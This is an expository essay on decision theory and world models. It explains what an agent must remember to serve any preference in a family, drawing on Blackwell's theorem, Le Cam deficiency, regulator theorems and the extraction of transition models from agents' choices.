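# What a World Model Must Represent to Serve Every Preference in a Family

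## What it means for a representation to be sufficient

A world model is an internal basis for predicting the world. Examples include a weather service's simulation and the learned numbers a robot's controller uses to predict what a push will do. No agent can store everything it observes, so every world model leaves things out. What it can safely leave out depends on how the agent will use the model. A robot that has to judge whether a drawer will open can forget the drawer's texture, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, but it must keep track of the possibility that a latch is holding the drawer shut.

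Choosing a representation is harder when the agent must decide what to remember before it knows whom it will serve. A household assistant might look over the house in the morning and get its instructions in the evening from a person it has never met. Can it keep a compact set of features, chosen without reference to any one person's values, and still act well for whoever gives the instructions? Statisticians, decision theorists and machine-learning researchers have worked on versions of this problem, usually under different names, and a few definitions apply across these fields.

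### Decisions, losses and posteriors

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma presents a decision problem as a table. Each row is an act available to the agent, each column is a state of the world the agent does not control, and each cell is the outcome of that act in that state. A utility function scores the outcomes according to what some person wants. In Thoma's example, a year on a boat has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. If the two states are equally likely, sailing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so sailing is the better choice under the standard theory. Statisticians usually use the negative of utility, called loss, which the agent tries to minimize.

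The agent uses what it has observed, x, to assign probabilities to the possible values of y, the thing it cares about but cannot see yet. These probabilities form the posterior distribution, P(y | x). If ℓ(a, y) is the loss from taking action a when the true value is y, the optimal action minimises the sum, over all y, of P(y | x) · ℓ(a, y).

The observation x enters that sum only through the posterior, so two observations with the same posterior pose the same problem for anyone whose losses depend only on a and y. The agent therefore never needs to remember more than the full posterior, and it may need less.

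A representation is the information about x that the agent keeps and can use when it acts. It is sufficient for a loss if some rule maps it to an optimal action for that loss.

### What a single loss needs

Suppose tomorrow will have no rain, light rain or heavy rain, and this evening's sky is one of three kinds. One person will carry an umbrella if the chance of any rain is above 0.5, and another will lay sandbags if the chance of heavy rain is above 0.2. Thresholds like these come from ordinary losses. If carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 2, then leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 2 × P(rain), which exceeds 1 when P(rain) is above 0.5. The sandbag threshold follows in the same way if an hour spent laying sandbags is a loss of 1 and a flooded cellar is a loss of 5.

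| Sky | No rain | Light | Heavy | Any rain | Umbrella | Sandbags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | no | no |
| Towering | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| Overcast | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | yes | yes |

An agent that serves only the umbrella carrier can give hazy and towering skies the same label, since both call for leaving the umbrella at home. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, groups inputs that have the same optimal action and calls this grouping the Bayes quotient. A representation is sufficient for the loss exactly when it never merges inputs from different groups. It is minimal when it makes those distinctions and no others. An earlier paper, *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009), merged predictive states that lead to the same decisions under a given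 utility function.

The standard losses of statistics differ a good deal in what they need:

- Zero-one loss charges 1 for a wrong guess and nothing for a right one. The best guess is the likeliest class, so the agent can forget everything else.
- Squared loss charges (a − y)². Its expected value is the squared distance from a to the mean of y, plus a variance that a does not affect, so only the mean matters.
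- Log loss applies to a forecaster who reports probabilities, and charges minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Only the true distribution minimises it, so the agent has to keep the whole posterior.

One person may need less information than another and still need something the other doesn't. If light rain means 5 millimetres and heavy rain 20, the mean rainfall is 6.5 millimetres both for a towering sky and for a sky with probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) of no, light and heavy rain. Someone who only has to predict the rainfall under squared loss can merge the two skies. The umbrella carrier cannot, because the chance of rain is 0.4 under the towering sky and 0.7 under the other.

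Sevetlidis also worked out a small example with known probabilities. A yes-or-no outcome depends on a sign with two values and a level with five. The sign determines which answer is more likely, and the level sets that answer's probability, from 0.55 to 0.95. A third variable, with seven values, is pure noise. Keeping the sign alone distinguishes 2 cases, adding the level makes 10, and adding the noise makes 70. All three representations support equally accurate guesses, but the best achievable log loss is 0.562 with the sign alone and 0.504 with either of the other two. With 10,000 training examples, the predictor using 70 cases did slightly worse than the one using 10 (0.507 against 0.504), because it had to estimate probabilities for more cases from the same data.

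When actions tie for optimal, there may be no single coarsest grouping. For example, light and heavy rain are equally likely under an overcast sky, so a zero-one guesser may say either. The agent could group that sky with skies where light rain is most likely or with skies where heavy rain is, but it cannot group all three kinds together. The members of each group must still share at least one optimal action. From here on, we assume that optimal actions are unique.

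### What a family needs

Now suppose the agent may later have to serve any loss in a set, called a family. In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) define the coarsest state sufficient for a family of tasks by merging two inputs only if every task in the family gives them the same answer. Here, the answer is the optimal action. A representation is sufficient for the family if it never merges inputs that this state keeps separate.

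Enlarging the family never makes this state coarser. The proof takes two lines:

1. If two inputs have the same optimal action for every member of the larger family, they have the same optimal action for every member of any smaller family inside it.
2. So whatever the larger family allows the agent to merge, the smaller family allows too.

A representation is insufficient if it gives the same label to two inputs for which some preference in the family requires different actions. No rule that uses only the label can choose correctly for both, and further computation on the label can't recover the distinction.

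In the rain example, an agent serving only the umbrella carrier can merge hazy with towering skies, and an agent serving only the person who lays sandbags can merge towering with overcast. An agent serving both people can make neither merger. To serve both, it is enough to know whether the chance of rain exceeds 0.5 and whether the chance of heavy rain exceeds 0.2. These two yes-or-no facts would still be enough if there were thousands of kinds of sky, since they sort any number of skies into at most four groups.

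When the thresholds vary freely, the agent must keep the exact values of both P(rain) and P(heavy). If two skies differ at all in their chance of rain, some umbrella carrier has a threshold between the two values and needs the agent to tell the skies apart. The same is true of heavy rain and sandbags. Keeping both probabilities amounts to keeping the full posterior, because the chance of a dry day is 1 − P(rain) and the chance of light rain is P(rain) − P(heavy).

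How much a representation must include depends on what the people in the family care about, rather than on how many of them there are. If the sandbag layers were removed, the probability of rain would be enough for infinitely many umbrella carriers with every possible threshold, even if the forecast distinguished a hundred amounts of rain. The lemma shows that adding people to a family never reduces what the representation must include, but it leaves open whether adding them increases it. A small family with varied concerns can need a more detailed representation than a large family whose members all care about the same thing.

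### Three measures of compactness

"Compact" has at least three meanings, and they can disagree.

The size of a representation is the number of real-valued statistics it contains. Each statistic is typically the expected value of some fixed function of the outcome, such as a mean or the probability of an event. A posterior over n outcomes needs at most n − 1 statistics, because probabilities sum to one. The count also needs a rule about which statistics are allowed, because otherwise one number could encode all the others and every representation would have size one. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.4 and 0.3 gives 0.43, which encodes both. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) shows more generally that a single real number can encode an entire probability distribution over the real line.

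Bits measure how much information a representation carries, whatever its form. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) applies this measure to reward-maximising agents and makes no claim about how they store the information.

The numbers 2, 10 and 70 above are counts of the cases a representation distinguishes. A count weights all cases equally, while an average number of bits gives less weight to rare ones.

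The two yes-or-no facts about rain have four possible combinations, so recording them takes at most two bits. Two exact probabilities are also only two statistics, but they have infinitely many possible values, so no finite number of bits is enough to encode every possible pair. Anyone who calls a world model compact should therefore specify whether they mean few statistics or few bits, since a model with few statistics may still need many bits.

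### Exact and approximate sufficiency

Allowing the agent small errors closes much of that gap. If it rounds P(rain) and P(heavy) to the nearest hundredth, there are 5,151 possible pairs, which fit in 13 bits. Rounding can cause a wrong decision only when the true probability is within 0.005 of the person's threshold, where the two actions are nearly equally good. The umbrella carrier loses at most 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 on average, and the sandbag layer at most 0.025. For every threshold, the extra loss is at most half a percent of the harm the person fears.

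*Le Cam meets LeCun* (2014) describes a statistical form of approximate sufficiency that holds for all losses at once, with the extra loss bounded by ε times the largest value the loss can take. The bound must scale with the loss in some way, because multiplying a person's losses by a thousand also multiplies the extra loss by a thousand, without changing any of their choices.

Sevetlidis (2026) proves in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* that, when there are finitely many outcomes, the extra log loss from using a representation equals the information about the outcome that the representation discards. Suppose hazy and towering skies are equally common and a representation merges them. The best available forecast for both is then the average, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the extra log loss on those evenings is about 0.052. Losing even this little information can seriously affect a particular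 person. The merger leaves the umbrella carrier's loss unchanged but raises the sandbag layer's by a third, from 0.75 to 1.

### Knowing the state, knowing the dynamics, and choosing the outcomes

So far the agent has made one decision about one evening. An agent that acts over time also has to know how the world changes, which means knowing the probability of each next state given the present state and the action it takes. This is a different kind of knowledge from knowing the current state. Someone with a perfect map of a maze may not know which corridor they are in. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) criticizes work on language models for often reducing world modelling to discovering the rules of a game and leaving out the tracking of what is currently hidden. The opposite mistake is as easy to make. An agent with a perfect posterior over tomorrow's rain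 may still be unable to predict whether sandbags laid today will be in place next week. A claim of sufficiency has to specify which kind of knowledge it covers and, for acting over time, how far ahead the agent must plan.

Choosing the list of outcomes also involves a guess about what people care about. A person with washing on the line cares whether the rain comes before noon, and the "full posterior" over none, light and heavy rain leaves that out. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, under which a description of an outcome is too coarse if the agent would strictly prefer that outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Applied strictly, the test leads to decision problems with enormous tables, which Leonard Savage, who founded this branch of decision theory, called "grand world" problems. Real agents solve coarser "small world" versions, which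 Joyce thinks is rational to the extent that they have good reason to expect the same solution from the grand-world problem. An agent that does not know whose preferences it will serve needs good reason to expect this for every preference in the family.

### The question and four answers

Can a compact representation, chosen without knowing which member of the family the agent will serve, be sufficient for every reasonable human preference? One answer is no, because a varied enough family forces the agent to keep everything relevant. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* argues this for an agent that stores information first and only later learns which "game" it is playing, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a related result about dynamics to agents that see only part of their world. de Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction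 before the target is known*, proves a strict version for finite problems, but notes that a restricted class of losses, or a tolerance for small errors, may allow coarser summaries. A second answer is that a few statistics are sufficient if the family has enough structure. In *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026), for example, the best choice depends on the unknown cost coefficients only through certain directions, often far fewer than the coefficients. A third answer is that the features come from the structure of the world, because most fine detail has no effect on anything far away, so very different agents end up tracking the same summaries. The last answer is that the features depend on values, so an agent has to know at least roughly what people want before it can tell which distinctions are worth keeping.

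## The case for the full posterior in single decisions

An agent that may have to serve anyone, whatever their preferences, must keep the whole posterior. For single decisions this is a theorem, and statisticians had most of the proof by the early 1950s. It is still an open question whether the theorem's assumptions fit an agent that serves people.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of evidence is better than another for every possible purpose. He used "experiment" to mean anything whose results have probabilities that depend on the unknown state of the world, such as a medical test or a robot's look around a house. One experiment is more informative than another if everyone can do at least as well with it, whatever their losses, prior probabilities and available actions.

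Suppose a test for a leaking pipe is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a leak, and someone flips 20% of its results at random before passing them on. A result passed on is right if the test was right and the result wasn't flipped, or if the test was wrong and the result was flipped, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the time. Statisticians call this 74% test a garbling of the 90% test because it is the 90% test with added noise that does not depend on whether there is a leak.

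No one prefers the 74% test, whatever their utility. Someone with the 90% test can flip a fifth of its results at random, act on them exactly as they would have acted on the 74% test, and face the same chances of every outcome. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved in general that a garbling is never more useful than the original experiment. The converse is also true, though less obvious. If everyone does at least as well with one experiment as with another, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell's 1951 proof of the converse covered only worlds with two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and extended it beyond the finite case.

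*On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a short proof of the converse by treating it as a game. Suppose that for every loss, some rule for acting on experiment E does at least as well as experiment F. One player picks a rule for using E, and the other picks a loss on which that rule does badly. By the minimax theorem, the order of play does not matter, so if every loss has a rule that does well on it, a single rule does well on all of them. Now let the actions be reports of what F would have shown. A rule that matches F for every loss must produce these reports with F's probabilities, since otherwise some loss would penalise the difference, and so the rule is the noise that turns E into F.

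Garbling also makes posteriors less dispersed. If the prior probability of a leak is 0.5, the 90% test gives a posterior of 0.9 or 0.1, and the 74% test gives 0.74 or 0.26. Each of the 74% test's posteriors is a weighted average of the 90% test's: 0.74 = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the general result that a more informative experiment gives more dispersed posteriors. The expected loss of each action is a straight-line function of the posterior. The best attainable loss follows the lowest of these lines, so its graph can bend only downwards, and averaging two posteriors before acting never reduces the expected loss, whatever losses the owner assigns to the outcomes.

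An agent's memory is a garbling of what it observed, because the agent computes the memory from the observation. By Blackwell's theorem, the memory serves everyone as well as the observation does only if the observation is also a garbling of the memory. The posterior meets this condition. Suppose two kinds of sky give the same probabilities of rain tomorrow. An agent that remembers only the probabilities can pick one of the two skies at random, in the proportions in which they occur, and the sky it picks predicts tomorrow's rain as well as the real one. A coarser memory fails the condition because it averages different posteriors, and some person's best action differs between them.

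### Two memories that nobody can rank

In most pairs of experiments, neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose a moisture gauge reads low 60% of the time and middling 40% of the time when there is no leak. When there is a leak, it reads middling 40% of the time and high 60% of the time. The agent can remember only one bit.

It could store whether the reading was low. A leak never produces a low reading, so treating every other reading as an alarm misses no leaks, but it gives a false alarm on 40% of the days without a leak. It could instead store whether the reading was high, which gives no false alarms but misses 40% of leaks. Suppose either of two householders might come home in the evening. One can shut off the water, for a loss of 1, while the other would have to dig up the floor, for a loss of 9. Either loses 10 if a leak goes untreated, and the probability of a leak is 50%.

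| Memory | Chance of a leak, no alarm | Chance of a leak, alarm | Expected loss, shutting off water | Expected loss, digging up floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or not | 0 | 0.71 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| High or not | 0.29 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

Blackwell's rule for two-result tests of a yes-or-no question is that one test is better than another for everyone only if its lowest posterior is at least as low as the other's and its highest is at least as high. Here the ranges are 0 to 0.71 and 0.29 to 1. Neither contains the other, so neither test is better for everyone.

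With the full reading, the householders' expected losses would be 0.7 and 4.7. Each one-bit memory matches that loss for one householder and exceeds it for the other. An agent that cannot store the full posterior therefore has to favor one householder when it decides what to drop, and it can't do that sensibly without some idea of who is coming home.

### Le Cam's deficiency

Blackwell's ranking is also fragile. One of his examples is a yes-or-no test in a world with three states, where the chance of a yes is 0 in the first state, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third. A second, nearly worthless test has chances of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. Adding noise to the first test always gives a middle chance halfway between the outer two, but 0.50 is not halfway between 0.49 and 0.52. The nearly worthless test is therefore not a garbling of the first, so somebody must prefer it.

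That person gains almost nothing by it. In the 1960s Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of such gains, called the deficiency. The deficiency of E relative to F is the error that remains when noise is added to E to imitate F as closely as possible. This error is the largest difference, over all events and states, between an event's probability under the imitation and its probability under F. Mariucci (2016) explains in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models* that if losses run from 0 to 1 and the deficiency is δ, then for any way of using F there is a way of using E whose expected loss is at most δ higher in every state.

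In Blackwell's example, the best imitation has chances of 0.4875, 0.5025 and 0.5175, each off by 0.0025, so choosing the good test raises nobody's expected loss by more than 0.0025. Replacing the 90% leak test with the 74% one has a deficiency of 0.16. For someone who loses 1 for a wrong guess and nothing for a right one, expected loss rises by the full 0.16, from 0.10 to 0.26. Van Rooyen proves that, for a given prior, the deficiency equals the largest gap in expected loss that any loss function can produce, relative to the size of the loss.

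A memory is approximately sufficient for everyone if its deficiency relative to the original observation is small. This lets the agent treat nearby posteriors as the same, though it does not always let the agent discard much. Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, gave examples with infinitely many unknown quantities in which one more observation still adds a fixed amount of value, however many came before it. An agent facing such a problem with a million observations could still make someone's decision noticeably worse by throwing one away.

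### The good regulator theorem

Blackwell and Le Cam compared sources of evidence. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a claim about whatever uses the evidence. They concluded, among other things, that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has been cited more than 1,700 times and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

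In the proof, a system is in some state, a regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which roughly means that they vary as little as possible. Suppose that in one particular state an optimal regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another. It could shift probability towards whichever of the two is more common overall. The outcomes would then vary less, so the regulator was not optimal. Therefore, in each state, every action an optimal regulator uses leads to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them. The simplest optimal regulator is a function from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

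That is a very weak sense of "model". If one action works in every state, a regulator that always takes it counts as a model of the system. The proof also lets the regulator see the state directly, so it has nothing to infer. Low entropy need not be good for anyone either. A heating system that holds a bedroom at 50°C every night is a perfect regulator by this standard. The word "every" in the title is also too strong, because Conant and Ashby admit that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, say the paper therefore fails to prove its title on its own terms.

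In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth considers a regulator that sees only an observation and must maximize expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator takes the same action for any two observations that give the same posterior, as if it had computed the posterior and then discarded the observation. Wentworth was unsure whether this also holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy, where the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to all the others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves that it does.

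These repaired versions describe how the regulator's outputs relate to its inputs. They still don't specify what it stores, as *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* stresses. A lookup table would satisfy them, and so would an agent that serves only umbrella carriers and stores a single yes or no.

### Wentworth's theorem about memory

Wentworth changes the set-up to get a conclusion about storage. The agent first receives an observation, x. It stores as little information about x as it can while still being able to play optimally. Later it receives a second input, g, which picks the "game" it is in. Then it acts, using only its memory and g. For the household assistant, x is what it sees in the morning and g is the evening's instruction.

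Each feature of the set-up is needed. If the assistant could look at the house again in the evening, it would not have to remember anything. If its memory were unlimited, it could keep every image it recorded and would not have to extract a model from them. If g never varied, it would need only what mattered in one game.

Wentworth also requires a "sufficiently rich set of games". Whenever two observations have different posteriors, there has to be at least one g for which the optimal play differs. The proof then goes as follows, assuming that the optimal play is unique:

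1. Two observations with the same posterior call for the same play in every game, so a memory that keeps no needless information merges them.
2. Two observations with different posteriors call for different play in at least one game. Since g is the same in both cases, the two memories must differ.
3. So two observations leave the same memory exactly when they have the same posterior.

Wentworth's conclusion survives without the uniqueness assumption, at the price of a more laborious proof.

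The memory is "equivalent" to the posterior in that each determines the other. The agent could store the label "case 17" instead of a list of probabilities, as long as every observation with that label has the same posterior and no other observation does. Someone who found the label would also need to know how the agent acts on it in the various games to work out the probabilities.

Step 2 relies heavily on the requirement that play be exactly optimal. Even if two posteriors differ by only one part in a million, the agent must keep them apart if the difference affects the optimal play in some game. The theorem also accounts for storage but not computation, so an encrypted copy of the posterior would count as a perfectly good memory even if breaking the code took a thousand years. van Rooyen acknowledges the same gap in the theory of experiments, which ignores how hard a decision rule is to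 carry out. A real agent might well do better with a cruder summary that it can use in time.

### How rich the set of games must be

A collection of simple bets is enough to meet the "sufficiently rich" condition. Suppose a ticket costs p and pays 1 if a certain outcome happens and nothing otherwise. Buying the ticket is worthwhile exactly when the probability of the outcome is above p.

The ticket's price acts as a threshold, like those of the umbrella carriers and sandbag layers. Any two different posteriors assign different probabilities to at least one outcome, and a ticket on that outcome priced between the two probabilities is worth buying under only one of the posteriors. By Wentworth's theorem, an agent that may have to decide whether to buy a single ticket, on any outcome and at any price, must therefore keep the whole posterior.

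The bettors in this family have simple values, since each cares about one outcome and has one price. Many ordinary precautions, such as buying insurance, have the same form.

Bets like these separate posteriors, and when there are only two outcomes, they are also enough to compare experiments. Blackwell had already shown that in this case, if one experiment is at least as good as another for every bettor, it is at least as good for every decision maker.

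The bets need to cover every outcome, though. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* finds that modelling the outcomes is enough for an agent with a single utility function, but that such an agent only needs to model the utility.

### Thermostats and other regulators without models

A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a thermostat keeps a room at the chosen temperature without modelling or learning anything. The objection is good against Conant and Ashby's title, but it has much less force against Wentworth's theorem, which does not apply to a device that always plays the same game and can read the temperature at any time.

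Virgo and colleagues treat thermostats differently. They consider deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and call an agent a good regulator if, from suitable starting points, it and its environment stay within a "good set" of states forever. For a thermostat, this set might contain every state in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. They prove that an observer can interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently in response to its sensor readings. These beliefs concern what is possible and do not involve probabilities. The theorem covers every good regulator, including an organism that regulates its own body temperature.

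Because the result is so general, the model may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for agents that seem to work without one. The beliefs also depend on the observer, who chooses the good set and the starting points. The result therefore does little to constrain an agent that has to serve strangers. It guarantees that someone can attribute beliefs to the agent, but not that those beliefs are detailed enough to help the next person who instructs it.

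Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, also objects that the regulator theorem holds only in limited settings, and treats a deterministic world and its regulator together as a single computer program. Other recent theorems apply to agents with multi-step goals, and their conclusions concern the world's dynamics rather than the posterior.

### What the full posterior costs

With ten possible outcomes, the posterior takes little storage if the agent may make small errors. Nine of the probabilities determine the tenth. At a precision of 0.01, each has about a hundred possible values and takes 6.6 bits, so the nine take roughly 60 bits. A more efficient code needs only 42, because most combinations of nine such numbers add up to more than one. The agent can round the ten probabilities to hundredths so that they still sum to one and their absolute errors total at most 0.05. If losses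 run from 0 to 1, acting on the rounded probabilities then raises anyone's average loss by at most 0.05.

A house has more than ten possible states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about it, such as whether the back door is locked and whether the kettle is full, have 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. At the same rate per probability, storing the posterior over them would take about seven million bits. That precision would still be too low, because the average combination has a probability of about one in a million, which would round to zero. A hundred facts have about 10³⁰ combinations, and no computer could list their probabilities.

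The memory required can be smaller than these figures for two reasons. First, the agent never needs a memory larger than the observation itself, because it can always store the observation and work out the posterior later. Second, the facts may be related in simple ways. If the twenty facts are independent of each other given what the agent has seen, twenty probabilities determine the full posterior and fit in about 133 bits. Research on natural abstractions studies how much structure of this general kind the world has.

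A designer can also reduce what the model must represent by choosing a shorter list of outcomes, but this limits which preferences the model can serve. The three-way rain forecast, for example, did not meet the needs of the person with washing on the line. Wentworth's theorem shows that the memory must contain everything relevant to a given system variable, but it does not address who chose that variable or whose interests they had in mind.

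The betting argument also becomes less plausible as the list of outcomes grows. With three kinds of weather, it is easy to believe that somebody cares about each one. With twenty facts about a house, each outcome is a complete combination of all twenty, so the argument requires someone with a stake in each of about a million combinations. People who bet only on single facts would need just 20 probabilities. If others also bet on whether two particular facts are both true, there are 190 pairs to add, for a total of 210 probabilities. A homeowner may well care whether the back door is unlocked while nobody is home, but it is much harder to find someone who would pay for a ticket on one exact combination of all twenty facts.

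## The case for a full transition model when acting over time

A posterior over tomorrow's outcomes is enough for an agent that acts once. An agent that acts repeatedly also needs to know what its own actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals contains a model of this, even if it was trained "model-free", meaning that its designers built in no model of the world. An observer can estimate the probability of each next state after each action from the agent's choices alone. This result concerns how the world changes when the agent acts, whereas Wentworth's theorem concerned what an agent remembers of its observations.

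### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent always sees the current state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and this dependence doesn't change over time. The agent must also be able to eventually reach any state from any other.

A goal in this setting is an event to bring about, such as reaching a certain state now, at the next step, or at some later time. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

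The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time. The agent has to meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or whether it plans ahead.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

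Suppose a household robot has to open a stiff lock, and each turn of the key works with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this number can find it as follows:

1. Choose a number of tries, say 50, and a threshold, k. On each try the robot goes to the locked door and turns the key. If the lock opens, the robot locks it again before the next try.
2. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can ring a bell and then open the lock at most k times in 50 tries, or flash a lamp and then open the lock more than k times.
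3. Note which signal it gives. Ringing the bell rules out the second way and flashing the lamp rules out the first, so the signal reveals the robot's choice.
4. Repeat this for higher and higher values of k, until the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k".
5. Divide that value of k by 50.

Both versions of the goal require the robot to turn the key 50 times, so it can't influence how often the lock opens and can only bet on the likelier range. The lock opens more than 14 times with probability 0.55 and more than 15 times with probability 0.43. An optimal robot therefore switches at k = 15, which gives 15/50 = 0.3.

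A less capable robot may switch at a slightly different point. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the less likely range only if that range is at least half as likely as the other. So it must switch at 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate between 0.28 and 0.32. The observer can recover the whole table of transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate of a probability P is at most

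√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with fifty tries has depth 101, because each try involves two sub-goals and the opening signal adds one. With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.42/90), or about 0.07. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves the bound. Even an agent that fails often must know a lot if it keeps some competence at very long goals. With δ = 0.9, the bound reaches the same 0.07 at a depth of 901.

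### Agents with only immediate goals

When n = 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no guarantee. Richens and colleagues show that no better formula would help if all of an agent's goals concern the next state. The best action for such a goal is the one most likely to lead to a desired state. If every action is equally likely to lead to one, any choice is optimal, whether the probability is 1% or 99%. An agent can therefore be optimal for every immediate goal without our being able to infer anything about the probabilities from its choices.

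The kind of goal matters here as well as the short horizon. The bettors also acted only once, but they needed the full posterior because they had to compare a probability with a price. The immediate goals in this theorem have no prices, so the robot only compares one action with another. With repeated-try goals, the observer can vary k as a ticket seller varies the price, which makes up for the missing prices.

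### Recovering the probabilities from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The extraction procedure saw only the agents' choices. It used simpler goals than the proof does, asking each agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

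| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals help less and less, probably because the remaining error comes from what the agents learned. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent with 10,000 steps of experience has tried each one 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries leaves a typical error of about 0.03, which is almost exactly the error in the last row.

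At every depth and amount of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure worked anyway because the agents did well on average. But these agents were model-based, and each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it does not test whether a model-free agent would acquire one. The evidence for that claim is the theorem.

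### Random choices, hidden states and fewer goals

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, though an agent that randomises must have a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between the bell and the lamp succeeds exactly half the time, however stiff the lock is, so it meets the standard for δ = 0.5 even though its choices reveal nothing about the lock. When the failure rate is below one half, the observer can look for the threshold at which the robot starts to favour the other signal. The guarantee is weaker, however, and for the stiff lock, with 50 tries and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error rises from about 0.07 to 0.11.

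The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so a blind robot can act at random until it has turned the key in the right place 50 times. Its only real decision is which signal to give at the start, which requires knowing the probability. It might achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer. It also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, since a blind agent could then be optimal without knowing the dynamics. Goals about the true state seem the right choice for an agent that serves people. A homeowner wants the door locked, whatever the robot's sensors show, though few homeowners would wait indefinitely for it.

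Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Written out in full, the choice between "at most k" and "more than k" successes includes every possible pattern of successes and failures, and 50 tries have about 10¹⁵ patterns. Each of Cifuentes's goals contains only two patterns, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. The number of goals needed grows in proportion to n, and for agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem, roughly as (log n)/n. With the stiff lock, 14 successes in a row are more likely than 50 failures in a row, but 15 successes are less likely. These two comparisons put the probability of success between about 0.29 and 0.30.

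These goals are simple to state, but even the best possible robot would get either 14 successes or 50 failures in a row only about five times in a hundred million attempts. The failure rate is measured relative to the best possible agent, so choosing the wrong run can count as a serious failure even though the robot had almost no chance anyway. An agent rewarded only when it succeeds would hardly ever learn which run to choose.

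### What memory must separate

An assistant that moves between houses may also have to work out which dynamics apply. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must infer from experience which of several environments they are in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state for the same goal, a near-optimal agent's memory on reaching that state must differ between the two environments.

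Suppose, for example, that in two environments every good policy passes through a certain junction, a wrong turn there loses 1, and the agent falls short of the optimum by at most 0.1. Ignoring any discount for delay, the agent must take the correct turn at least 90% of the time in each environment. If the correct turn differs between the two, the distributions of the agent's memories must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

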